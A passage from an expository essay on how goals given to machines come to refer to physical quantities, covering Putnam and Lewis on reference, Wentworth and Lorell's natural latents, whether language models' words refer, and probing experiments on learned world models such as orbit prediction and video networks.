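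This test gives a sensible result for the thermostat above the radiator. The thermostat's actions bring the air around the sensor to 20 degrees, so `room_temp` refers to the temperature of that air. But the test assumes that the agent's beliefs are true, since an agent that misjudges its actions gets results it didn't want. It also leaves the qua problem unsolved, because a woman who strokes Nana also strokes a part of Nana, and Devitt doubts that causal history alone can determine whether the name refers to the whole or the part.

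In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis answered Putnam differently, by proposing that some properties are more eligible referents than others. As Chalmers explains in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, a property is more natural the closer it is to the fundamental properties of physics, and a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with making speakers' beliefs true. "Gold" therefore refers to the element and not to a category that includes fool's gold. "Cat" doesn't refer to Betty and Chad, since a cat and a cherry have little in common.

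Lewis argues in *New Work* that physicists discover natural properties and laws together. They have good reason to believe in a property such as the "colour" of quarks if they can't find a satisfactory system of laws without it. Brevity alone is a poor guide, because someone could define a predicate $F$ that applies to things only in worlds where a certain theory is true, and then state the whole theory as "everything is $F$". A learned model could likewise be very short in its own internal code without containing any natural quantities.

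Lewis's proposal could help with "mass", since proper mass doesn't depend on the observer and is arguably more natural than relativistic mass. It helps less with a thermometer that responds to both air and walls. The air temperature is more natural than an average of air and wall temperatures whose weights depend on the surface of the thermometer's bead, but that average may be what a heating engineer means. Chalmers argues that if naturalness could override what informed speakers would say on reflection, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers concludes that naturalness matters mainly where speakers intend it to, more for "mass" than for "weight". On that view, naturalness helps settle what a designer's goal refers to mainly when the designer intends a natural quantity.

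As Button notes, there may be no single most natural interpretation. Temperature and coldness, for example, seem about equally natural, and physicists use both in formulas.

### Which rival interpretations matter to a goal

The choice between temperature and coldness need not affect what a machine does. Anders Celsius's original scale of 1742 ran backwards, with water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100, so a room at 20 °C would have been at 80. If a programmer rewrote the room controller for that scale, changing the conversion from the thermometer, the target, and the comparison that turns on the heater, the heater would come on at the same moments as before.

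The same holds for any agent that chooses actions by expected utility. Suppose a rule $\pi$ gives each state $s$ in the agent's model a new label, and the probabilities and utilities move with the labels:

$$P'(\pi(s) \mid a) = P(s \mid a), \qquad U'(\pi(s)) = U(s)$$

Then every action $a$ has the same expected utility as before, because the sum contains the same terms:

$$\sum_{s} P'(\pi(s) \mid a)\,U'(\pi(s)) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

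Putnam's permutation is equally harmless if one applies it to every possible situation and not only the actual one. Suppose a robot has the goal "Betty is fed". On the permuted interpretation, "Betty" refers to the cherry, and "is fed" applies to the cherry exactly when someone has fed Betty. The robot succeeds in the same situations on both interpretations, and in practice it fills the cat's bowl. (Button discusses a complication raised by Vann McGee. If a name must refer to the same object in every situation, a permutation is harder to construct when some of the objects might not have existed.)

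The system can malfunction if someone relabels only part of it. If the programmer changes the thermometer conversion but forgets to change the rest, the heater will come on when `room_temp` falls below 20 on the reversed scale, meaning the room is hotter than 80 °C.

Two interpretations can also agree about everything an agent has done so far and disagree about what it should do next. Suppose a controller heats an empty house on winter nights whenever this costs less than €10. It might assign a 1 percent chance to the pipes freezing and a cost of €1,000 to the damage, or a 10 percent chance and a cost of €100. Heating is worth €10 under both interpretations. But on a night when the pipes are certain to freeze unless the house is heated, and heating would cost €150, the controller should heat the house only if its damage figure is €1,000. If an engineer inferred the wrong figure from the controller's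 behaviour and gave it to a new controller with a better weather forecast, the new controller would make the wrong decision on such a night.

Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that choices radically underdetermine an agent's beliefs and desires in general. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, also notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world model with a goal. Knowing one of the pair makes the other much easier to infer. For example, an observer who knows that the damage figure is €1,000 can infer the controller's 1 percent estimate from the price at which it stops heating. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this kind of inference to whole causal models. If an observer knows an agent's utilities, and the agent responds nearly optimally to a wide range of changes in its environment, the observer can work out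 from its choices how it believes the relevant parts of that environment affect one another.

A designer can ignore a rival interpretation if it ranks every available action in the same order as the intended one. The air temperature and the weighted average in the old house fail this test because they lead to opposite heater settings.

### The pointers problem

Relabelling is harmless only if the model and the goal change together. Usually, though, a person states the goal in terms of their own model, and a machine with a different model has to carry it out. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this difficulty the pointers problem.

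Most of what people want concerns latent variables. Someone who leaves a holiday house for the winter wants the pipes not to freeze. That is a wish about the pipes and not about any sensation the owner will have, and it is also not a wish to believe that the pipes are fine. The owner can only act on an estimate, which one can write as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(Z) \mid a,\, M_{\text{owner}}\,\big]$$

where $u$ is the owner's utility, $a$ an action and $Z$ the latent variables in the owner's model $M_{\text{owner}}$. A machine could evaluate this expression as it stands, but it would then inherit the owner's mistakes about how pipes freeze. If it uses its own, more accurate model instead, that model may contain no $Z$ for $u$ to apply to.

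The choice is awkward in the case of the engineer who believed in caloric. On a simple version of the caloric theory, rubbing two pieces of metal together squeezes out caloric they already contain, so the metal should eventually stop giving off heat. Count Rumford showed in the 1790s, by boring cannon, that it doesn't stop. A machine that relied on the engineer's model would therefore mispredict how much friction heats the room, while one that relied on modern physics would have no caloric to regulate.

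*The Pointer Resolution Problem* gives an example from ethics. An 18th-century altruist is deciding whether to eat meat and asks you whether animals have souls. You could explain why "soul" isn't what the altruist cares about, and probably lose your listener, or you could work out what the altruist wanted to know and answer yes or no. Answering this way requires translating the altruist's concepts into yours. One reader objected that "moral status", the modern replacement, may be about as confused as "soul", in which case the translation would still not arrive at a well-defined concept.

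### A condition that forces models to agree

In everyday life, translation between models works much better than we would expect from Quine's argument. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a few examples. So few examples carry little information, so babies must have narrowed down the possible referents before hearing the word. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when such agreement is guaranteed rather than just common.

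Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models $M^A$ and $M^B$ of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as measurements from two parts of a room. Each agent has its own latent variable, $\Lambda^A$ or $\Lambda^B$, which may be a collection of quantities. The question is whether Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

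The agents must make the same predictions, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on observables:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^A) = P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^B)$$

Each agent's latent must also account for everything the two observations have in common. This condition is mediation. Once you know the latent, learning one observation tells you nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

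A latent is redundant if one can work it out from either observation alone, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. Given the value of Bob's latent, the observations are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other in her model, and also in Bob's because the agents make the same predictions. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

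The converse is also true. Bob can choose $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. He could equally choose $X_2$. If Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which makes it redundant. So, given agreement on observables and mediation, Alice can guarantee the translation if and only if her latent is natural.

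When two agents both have natural latents over the same observations, each latent is a function of the other. This theorem is consistent with using either temperature or coldness, and the choice doesn't matter as long as someone converts the goal along with the variable. The theorem doesn't provide that conversion, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

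### Gas and coins

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Take two small, well-separated chunks of the gas, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in each. Either chunk gives a very good estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Molecular collisions scramble the remaining detail, so once the temperature is known, one chunk provides almost no further information about the other.

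The speeds of $N$ molecules determine the absolute temperature to within a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/(3N)}$. A cubic millimetre of room air has about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ molecules, so their speeds determine its temperature to within one or two millionths of a degree.

The example is only approximate, and Alice's rounding matters. If she records temperature to a hundredth of a degree, the chunks will almost always agree, but mediation fails because they still share finer information that her variable leaves out. If she records it to a few millionths of a degree, mediation nearly holds, but the chunks will often disagree about the last digit. The translation into Bob's model might then be off by a few millionths of a degree, which doesn't matter for heating a room.

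The theorem allows for such errors and measures them as entropy, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and each observation leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about a nearly redundant variable $\Lambda'$, then the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once the mediator $\Lambda$ is known satisfies

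$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a bent coin. Carol treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin in two batches of 1,000, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and notes the median of each, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The coin's bias is an exact mediator, since the batches are independent once the bias is known. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will give the same median unless the coin is almost fair.

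The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The probability of this is 0.06, and the uncertainty in those cases is about one bit.

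The theorem then limits the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, to $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits, and a more careful proof lowers this to 0.058 bits. Direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, and the two medians differ in slightly under 2 percent of cases. The same limit applies to any other mediator. If Bob has never heard of bias and explains the flips by the shape of the coin, he can infer Carol's median from the shape almost as reliably.

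The median is not a natural latent. Coins that land heads 60 percent and 90 percent of the time have the same median, so the median leaves much of what the batches share unexplained. Carol can still translate it, because the main theorem requires only redundancy on her side. As with Dretske's toad, a goal term has a more definite referent if separate sets of evidence can each determine its value.

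### Where the guarantee stops

Real agents never make exactly the same predictions, and a small difference in predictions can produce a large difference in latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Suppose Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, or one in $10^{15}$. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no relationship between input and output to explain. Under its owner's predictions, each latent meets the conditions for naturalness to within about a billionth of a bit.

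Alice and Bob each model a box of gas with a partition. Alice is nearly sure that the partition has a hole, so her model has one temperature for the gas. Bob is nearly sure that it is solid and insulating, so his model has two temperatures, one for each side. An instruction to keep the gas at 20 °C therefore refers to one temperature in Alice's model but could refer to either of two in Bob's.

One reader doubted that this is a defect, because a short report of a decisive experiment should be able to reorganise a scientist's concepts. That seems right, and 50 bits is strong evidence. But it means close agreement on average doesn't guarantee a translation. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the two hypotheses and a probability for each. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* later showed that if a latent stays natural when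 the weights on several hypotheses change, it is approximately natural under each of them. This offers a partial check, which the temperature of the gas as a whole would fail as more weight went to the solid partition.

Agreement on observables also extends only to the conditions that the predictions cover. In a sealed, rigid container, the pressure of a gas is proportional to its absolute temperature, so each is a function of the other and the two are equally natural latents. If an agent is given a piston, it can raise the pressure by 10 percent either by heating the gas from 20 °C to 49 °C or by pushing in the piston and letting the heat escape, which leaves the gas at 20 °C. A designer can't use the theorem to determine which quantity the agent's variable will follow, because the two had always varied together before. The theorem is therefore less useful for goals than for predictions,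 since an agent with a goal is likely to create new conditions.

The agents must also divide their observations in the same way. Temperature is a natural latent if they divide the gas by region. But if $X_1$ is the positions of all the molecules and $X_2$ is their velocities, temperature isn't redundant, because in an ideal gas the positions carry no information about it. The size of the pieces matters too. You can learn very little about whether a die is loaded from a single roll, but a lot from 500, so the bias is a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls but not over individual rolls. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a machine will divide the world into the pieces its designers would choose.

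For many pairs of observations, no useful natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if the observations satisfy some exact constraint, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, and are otherwise independent. Noise usually rules this out. Suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and each of two sensors is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. The state of the room accounts for all the correlation between their readings, but a single reading leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about that state. The theorem's bound on the error is then 1.44 bits, which guarantees nothing about a variable that contains only one bit. A hundred independent readings from each sensor would solve the problem, because the majority would almost always be right.

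These conditions are demanding, and Levine calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of when models must translate into one another. Levine also mentions Sam Eisenstat's condensation, an approach which concerns how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions.

### Two thermometers in an old house

In the old house, where the air is at 22 °C and the walls are at 16 °C, one quantity meets the conditions and one does not. Two identical thermometers in the room each exchange heat equally readily with the air and the walls, so both read 19 °C. Alice explains the readings with two latent variables, the air temperature and the wall temperature. Bob explains them with one, the average of Alice's two, which he calls the room's effective temperature. They predict the same thermometer readings.

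| Quantity | Explains everything the readings share | Recoverable from either reading alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average of air and wall temperatures | yes | yes |
| Air and wall temperatures together | yes | no |
| Air temperature alone | no | no |

The average temperature is a natural latent, so any model that explains why the two thermometers agree must contain it in some form. If Alice's goal is to keep the average at 20, Bob can carry it out. But a model need not contain the air temperature, and Bob's doesn't. His value of 19 fits air at 22 and walls at 16, but it also fits air and walls both at 19, so the air temperature can't be recovered from his model. If Alice asks Bob to keep the air at 20, her instruction refers to a quantity in her model that has no counterpart in his.

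Polished shields and fans would help, but more thermometers of the same kind would not. If only one thermometer were shielded, Bob could still build his model around the other, and Alice's instruction would at best refer to a particular instrument's reading. If both were shielded, either reading would be enough to recover the air temperature, and Bob couldn't explain why the readings agree without a variable that determines the air temperature.

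## Whether a trained network's terms and variables refer to the quantity

Bob's model of the old house predicts every thermometer reading but has no variable for the air temperature. The same could be true of a trained neural network, and we couldn't tell from its predictions. Designers can also now state a goal in words instead of code, by typing "keep the room temperature at 20 °C" into a system built on a language model, a network that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. The word "temperature" then appears in the instruction, in the plan the system writes, and in its report that the room is warm enough. Whether the word refers to temperature in these places is a separate question from whether anything inside the network tracks the temperature.

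### Words learned from text alone

A language model trained only on text has had no contact with a warm room or a thermometer. Its input is strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for, so a sceptic concludes that its words stand for nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the sceptic's standard for reference is too demanding.

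Suppose some ants walking through sand leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern isn't about anyone. Now suppose a friend, Luke, sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credited him with this proof, which was Gödel's. Luke's message is false about Peano, so the name must refer to Peano, even though Luke has no way of telling him from Gödel. It refers because its history leads back to Peano through other people's use, as Kripke and Putnam would have said. The text that trains a language model has the same kind of history, whether or not the model can trace it.

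Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as a member of a community of speakers. As evidence that it does, they point out that it converses much as members do, but they don't claim to have shown that its words refer. One objection is that a speaker must also intend to use a word as the community uses it. They answer that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without any idea of what reference is, and they leave open whether a model can have it. They also give the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned to write through a screen. Most people would say that Izzy's words refer. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is a person, and the example doesn't show that a model has whatever intentions Izzy has.

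In *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply published in 2025, the philosopher Gary Ostertag argues that a word's history can't fix its reference unless each new speaker intends to keep that reference, as Kripke required. History alone explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than Putnam's XYZ, since there was never any XYZ on Earth, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since every sample of water that anyone ever pointed at also contained oxygen.

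Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, because chemists use the word "water" in more than one way. A chemist who asks for warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept the ordinary mixture of isotopes, but may reject it when measuring a reaction rate that depends on the isotopes. Laypeople would have to defer to the right set of uses, and Ostertag doubts that they could do so without beliefs or intentions.

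This is the qua problem again, so the objection also applies to "temperature", and to people's words as much as to a model's. If anything settled what people's words refer to, it must have been something besides history. That could have happened before the text reached the model, since on Devitt and Sterelny's repair only the person who introduces a name needs to have the right category in mind. Ostertag could answer that inheriting the reference still takes an intention to conform. He concludes that nothing in principle stops models' words from referring if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either is true.

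### Meanings that are not ours

Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, question whether conditions drawn from human speech should apply to machines. Metasemantics is the study of what makes words mean what they do. They think its findings are contingent, so that Kripke's theory would be false of people's language if they ignored the history of names and refused to let experts correct them. In an earlier book, they tried to strip the specifically human details out of existing theories so the theories would cover AI systems. In this paper, they consider whether an AI system's words might get their meaning in a wholly different way. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the meaning of "snow is white" might depend partly on how the archive that supplied its training text collects web pages.

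One worry is that any fact could then count as giving something a meaning. For example, someone could say that a pet rock reports snow because of how its quartz crystals are arranged. Cappelen and Dever accept that such a proposal needs a justification, and they look for it in what meanings are for, such as passing on information or making sense of what a system does. The arrangement of the crystals serves no such purpose. But Cappelen and Dever describe their discussion as exploratory, and the examples show only that unfamiliar meanings are possible.

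The meanings could also be unfamiliar. Suppose people in a town are dying younger, and a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records traces this to a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent weather system. The factor may fit no human category. Cappelen and Dever point out two ways we could introduce a word for it. We could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the system's red light flash", but this works like "the temperature is whatever this thermometer shows", and rewiring the light would change which things are gloobish. We could instead use the word to name the feature itself, but then we would have to know what makes the system's signal a signal about that feature.

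They also deny that a system that outputs English words must mean by them what English speakers mean. A system could print "temperature" and mean something closer to Bob's average of air and walls. This seems more likely for a model that also learned from sensors and attached the word to a category of its own than for one trained only on human text, where the word's connections to other words come from people.

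### An instruction containing "temperature" or "mass"

When a person types an instruction, "temperature" in it refers to whatever that person uses the word to refer to. The dispute about whether a model's words refer doesn't change this, but it does affect the words the system produces, including any instructions it passes to other programs. If those words don't refer, the system's report that the room is at 20 °C is neither true nor false, even when the room is freezing.

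Even if a network's terms and variables do refer to the quantity, this can't reassure a designer, because a term can refer to something despite almost any mistake about it. Someone who wrongly believes that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem can still refer to Peano by name, but when asked for a portrait of him, may look up who proved the theorem and bring back one of Gödel. Likewise, a system's word "temperature" could refer to temperature because of the word's history, while the system acts as though temperature were the amount of heat a thing contains. Told to cool the hottest thing first, it would cool a lukewarm bath before a cup of hot tea, because the bath contains more heat.

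A model that inherits a word's reference from the history of its use also inherits any indeterminacy in that reference. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that context can settle which sense of an ambiguous word a model is using. If "kiwi" means the bird in some sentence, the model should assign a higher probability to the names of other birds in its place. This works because people write about fruit and birds differently. They also write about proper and relativistic mass differently, but only in physics, and nothing in "increase the mass of the water in this flask" indicates which is meant. A model trained on modern textbooks can list the candidate meanings, which Newton could not, but it can't tell from the list which one the user wants.

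### A network that predicts orbits

A designer who does not trust a goal stated in words might instead define it over the network's internal state, by finding the part that tracks the temperature and telling the agent to hold it at 20. This assumes that a network needs such a part to predict well.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the assumption on planets. Kepler could predict orbits from their shape, but Newton explained them by forces, and the researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would go beyond Kepler. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. Its $R^2$ on new systems was above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share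 of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.)

To find out what the network had learned, they devised an inductive bias probe. Any learner that sees only a few examples must guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to guess in one way and not another. The procedure starts from a candidate world model that assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. The experimenter makes up many small datasets $D$ whose answers depend only on the state, trains a copy of the network a little further on each, and examines its answers $\hat m_D$ on inputs outside the dataset. If there are finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, two numbers summarise the result:

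$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \ne \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

The first score is high if the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and the second is high if it distinguishes inputs in different states. Both are needed because a network that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score on the first. For a room, one would teach copies of the network various made-up facts about temperature and check whether each copy gives the same answers for two different histories that end at 20 °C.

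For the orbits, the state was the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the answers were numbers. Vafa and colleagues trained 100 copies of the network on 100 examples each and compared them with a method that had direct access to the state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were similar.

They then trained it further to predict gravitational force, on thousands of solar systems. A program for symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, looked for the law behind the network's predictions in five random samples. The true law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found these instead:

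| Sample | Law behind the network's predictions | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ | $m_1$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | $m_2$, $r$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | $m_2$, $r$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ | $m_2$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | $m_1$, $r$ |

Three of the five laws leave out distance. A simple method with access to the true state found the correct law in all five samples, so the examples were sufficient to find it.

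The test is harder than it looks, though. By Newton's laws a planet's acceleration is its force divided by its own mass, and that mass cancels:

$$a = \frac{1}{m_{\text{planet}}}\cdot\frac{G\,m_{\text{planet}}\,m_{\text{sun}}}{r^2} = \frac{G\,m_{\text{sun}}}{r^2}$$

Planets of different masses follow the same orbits around a heavy sun, so a network that has only their positions doesn't need to represent their masses. Two features of the experiments show that the missing mass doesn't fully explain the wrong force laws. The further training included two true force values from every test system, which should have left only the distance to account for. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal something about the masses, and the law came out as $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

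Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead group situations by what they need for their predictions. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same moves as the right one. Other information about the board was not entirely lost, since after further training a transformer could tell which colour had more pieces 96 percent of the time. But training on a small amount of new data mostly didn't recover this information.

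In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of their answers were poor, though newer models may well do better. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so a model can use the word "force" correctly while its extrapolations follow something other than that law.

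### Getting the force back

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three choices in the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially gave each bin a random code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. A linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to a known quantity, recovered the coordinates from the trained codes with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to compute distances and, from them, forces.

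Feeding in the coordinates as continuous numbers solved this problem, but small errors then built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors.

The network still didn't represent force well until they shortened its context, meaning the number of past positions it could use. A simple approximation shows why this matters. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

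$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2, \qquad \vec a_t = -GM\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

Two positions are enough to predict the third, but only by way of the acceleration. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes found this difference:

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
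|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the long context also made more accurate predictions, so someone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one with the worse force variable. The choice would matter once the agent could act, because after a spacecraft fires its engine, its earlier positions lie on its old ellipse, while the formula for gravity still holds.

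Liu and colleagues describe the network with the short context as Newtonian, but their data can't establish that its variable represents force. Every orbit in their main dataset has $GM = 1$, and the planet's mass is never used. Force, acceleration and $1/r^2$ are therefore proportional, so a probe for one also finds the others. Doubling the sun's mass would double the force at a given distance but wouldn't change a variable that encodes $1/r^2$. Training on these orbits wouldn't have determined which of the two the variable followed. The sealed gas presents a similar problem because its pressure and temperature always rise together.

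### Direction in video, and a finger that pushes objects

In a large network trained on video, a quantity may have no single variable to attach a goal to. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, made videos of a ball rolling with a known speed, direction and acceleration, and probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read direction only from about a third of the way through, the same depth at which they could first distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones.

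The researchers then removed the combination of numbers that best predicted direction, looked for another, and repeated this until they could find no more, which took 40 to 50 rounds. Shifting the internal state along one of these combinations hardly changed the direction that a probe read from it, which remained more than 80 degrees from the intended one. Shifting all of them together brought the error below half a degree. A goal written over one combination could therefore be met while the rest of the network's state still encoded the old direction. Joseph and colleagues scored these interventions by the direction they could decode afterwards, so the result doesn't show that the network would have predicted a different path for the ball. They also found that the information about direction overlapped little with the information that separated possible videos from impossible ones, which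 suggests that the network has no variable for direction that every task uses.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, compared what a probe can read from a network with what the network forecasts. In their simulated world, a robot finger pushes round objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Drag determines how quickly a sliding object slows down, and stiffness determines how sharply an object pushes back. The networks learned from 4,000 short episodes to predict what would happen after each action.

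Supplying touch readings as input made no difference. A linear probe's $R^2$ for stiffness was −0.01, although a separate network trained directly to estimate stiffness from the touch sensors reached 0.78. When the original network had to predict the touch readings, the probe's $R^2$ rose to 0.43 without touch as an input and 0.50 with it. Tan and colleagues explain that a quantity reduces the prediction error only if it changes the average of what the network must predict. Stiffness barely affects how an object moves, so a network that predicts only images can reduce its error without representing it.

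They measured use by a ratio of slopes:

$$S = \frac{\text{change in the forecast per unit of the quantity}}{\text{change in the true outcome per unit of the quantity}}$$

$S$ is 1 if the forecast depends on the quantity as strongly as the outcome does, 0 if the forecast ignores it, and negative if it gets the effect backwards. One set of networks had extra training targets designed to make each hidden quantity easy to read. Another set received the true values directly.

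| Hidden quantity | $R^2$ of a probe, with added targets | $S$, with added targets | $S$, given the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The figures for mass and stiffness concern the predicted effect of a push, and those for drag concern how far an object slides after the finger lets go. Even when a network was given the true mass as an input, its predictions depended on mass only about half as much as they should have.

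When objects slid freely, the two measures also ranked two networks in opposite order. One network's forecast slides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate ($S = 1.04$), although a probe only partly recovered drag from it. A probe could read drag almost perfectly from a network with the added targets on the same slides, but that network's forecast slides grew longer as drag increased.

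### Decodable, used, and referring

A quantity is decodable from a network if some simple function of the network's internal numbers matches the quantity on new data. Even an untrained network can meet this test. Using recordings from a real robot arm, Tan and colleagues decoded the current force from an untrained network with an $R^2$ of 0.91, because force was among the inputs and the random connections passed it along. After they trained the network to predict only what the camera would show, $R^2$ fell to −0.16. When the training targets also included force, it was 0.88.

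A network uses a quantity if its predictions or actions depend on it. One can test this by varying the quantity, as with the finger, or by interfering with the network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, interfered with small networks that predicted the motion of colliding and hidden objects. They suppressed the part of the internal state from which a probe could read contact, then suppressed random parts for comparison. The effect was clearest on predictions during collisions. The comparison was less clear for hidden objects, where predictions got worse but the damage was not always specific to the part they had suppressed.

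Reference requires more than use and decodability, because a variable that refers to a quantity can have the wrong value. When the sun shines on the thermometer, the controller still uses `room_temp` and anyone can decode the bead's temperature from it, but its value is wrong because a programmer meant it to hold the air's temperature. Nobody decides what a learned variable should hold. Perhaps training determines its referent, so that the variable refers to whatever it had to follow for the predictions to succeed. This fits Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that we look at what meanings are for, and it makes a variable's use better evidence of reference than its decodability. But in the orbit data, force and $1/r^2$ would have made the predictions succeed equally well, so it would be indeterminate which of them the variable refers to.

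A goal attached to an internal variable doesn't need the variable to refer on its own, because the designer can say which quantity the goal is about. What it needs depends on how the agent uses it. An agent that plans with a world model chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a f\big(\hat h(a)\big)$$

where $\hat h(a)$ is the internal state it forecasts for action $a$ and $f$ is the function that scores the quantity in that state. An ordinary probe test checks $f$ on states that come from real observations. The agent applies it to forecasts, including forecasts for actions nobody has tried. If the goal is to pick out the object with the most drag, decodability is enough, because the agent only has to read a value. If the goal is to slide an object up to a line, the forecasts must also respond to drag correctly. An agent whose forecasts lengthen with drag would push the high-drag objects too gently, and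 they would stop short.

Both tests can still mislead if the intended quantity never varied separately from the other candidates. The finger experiments avoid this for mass, drag and stiffness by setting each object's three values independently. Tan and colleagues could do this, and compare every forecast with the true value, because their simulator stores an object's mass as a number. They would have had to measure the mass of a real object.

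## Rewards written over simulator variables

A designer who writes a reward over a simulator's exact values can still pick the wrong variable, or rely on a simulated world that doesn't behave as intended.

### What a simulator stores

MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, records the positions of objects as joint coordinates. A free object such as a brick has seven coordinates, three for its position and four for its orientation. A hinge such as a knee has one, the angle in radians. The engine also stores velocities and calculates which surfaces are touching and how hard they press on each other. A program runs the simulation by calling MuJoCo's step function repeatedly, and each call advances it by a fraction of a second.

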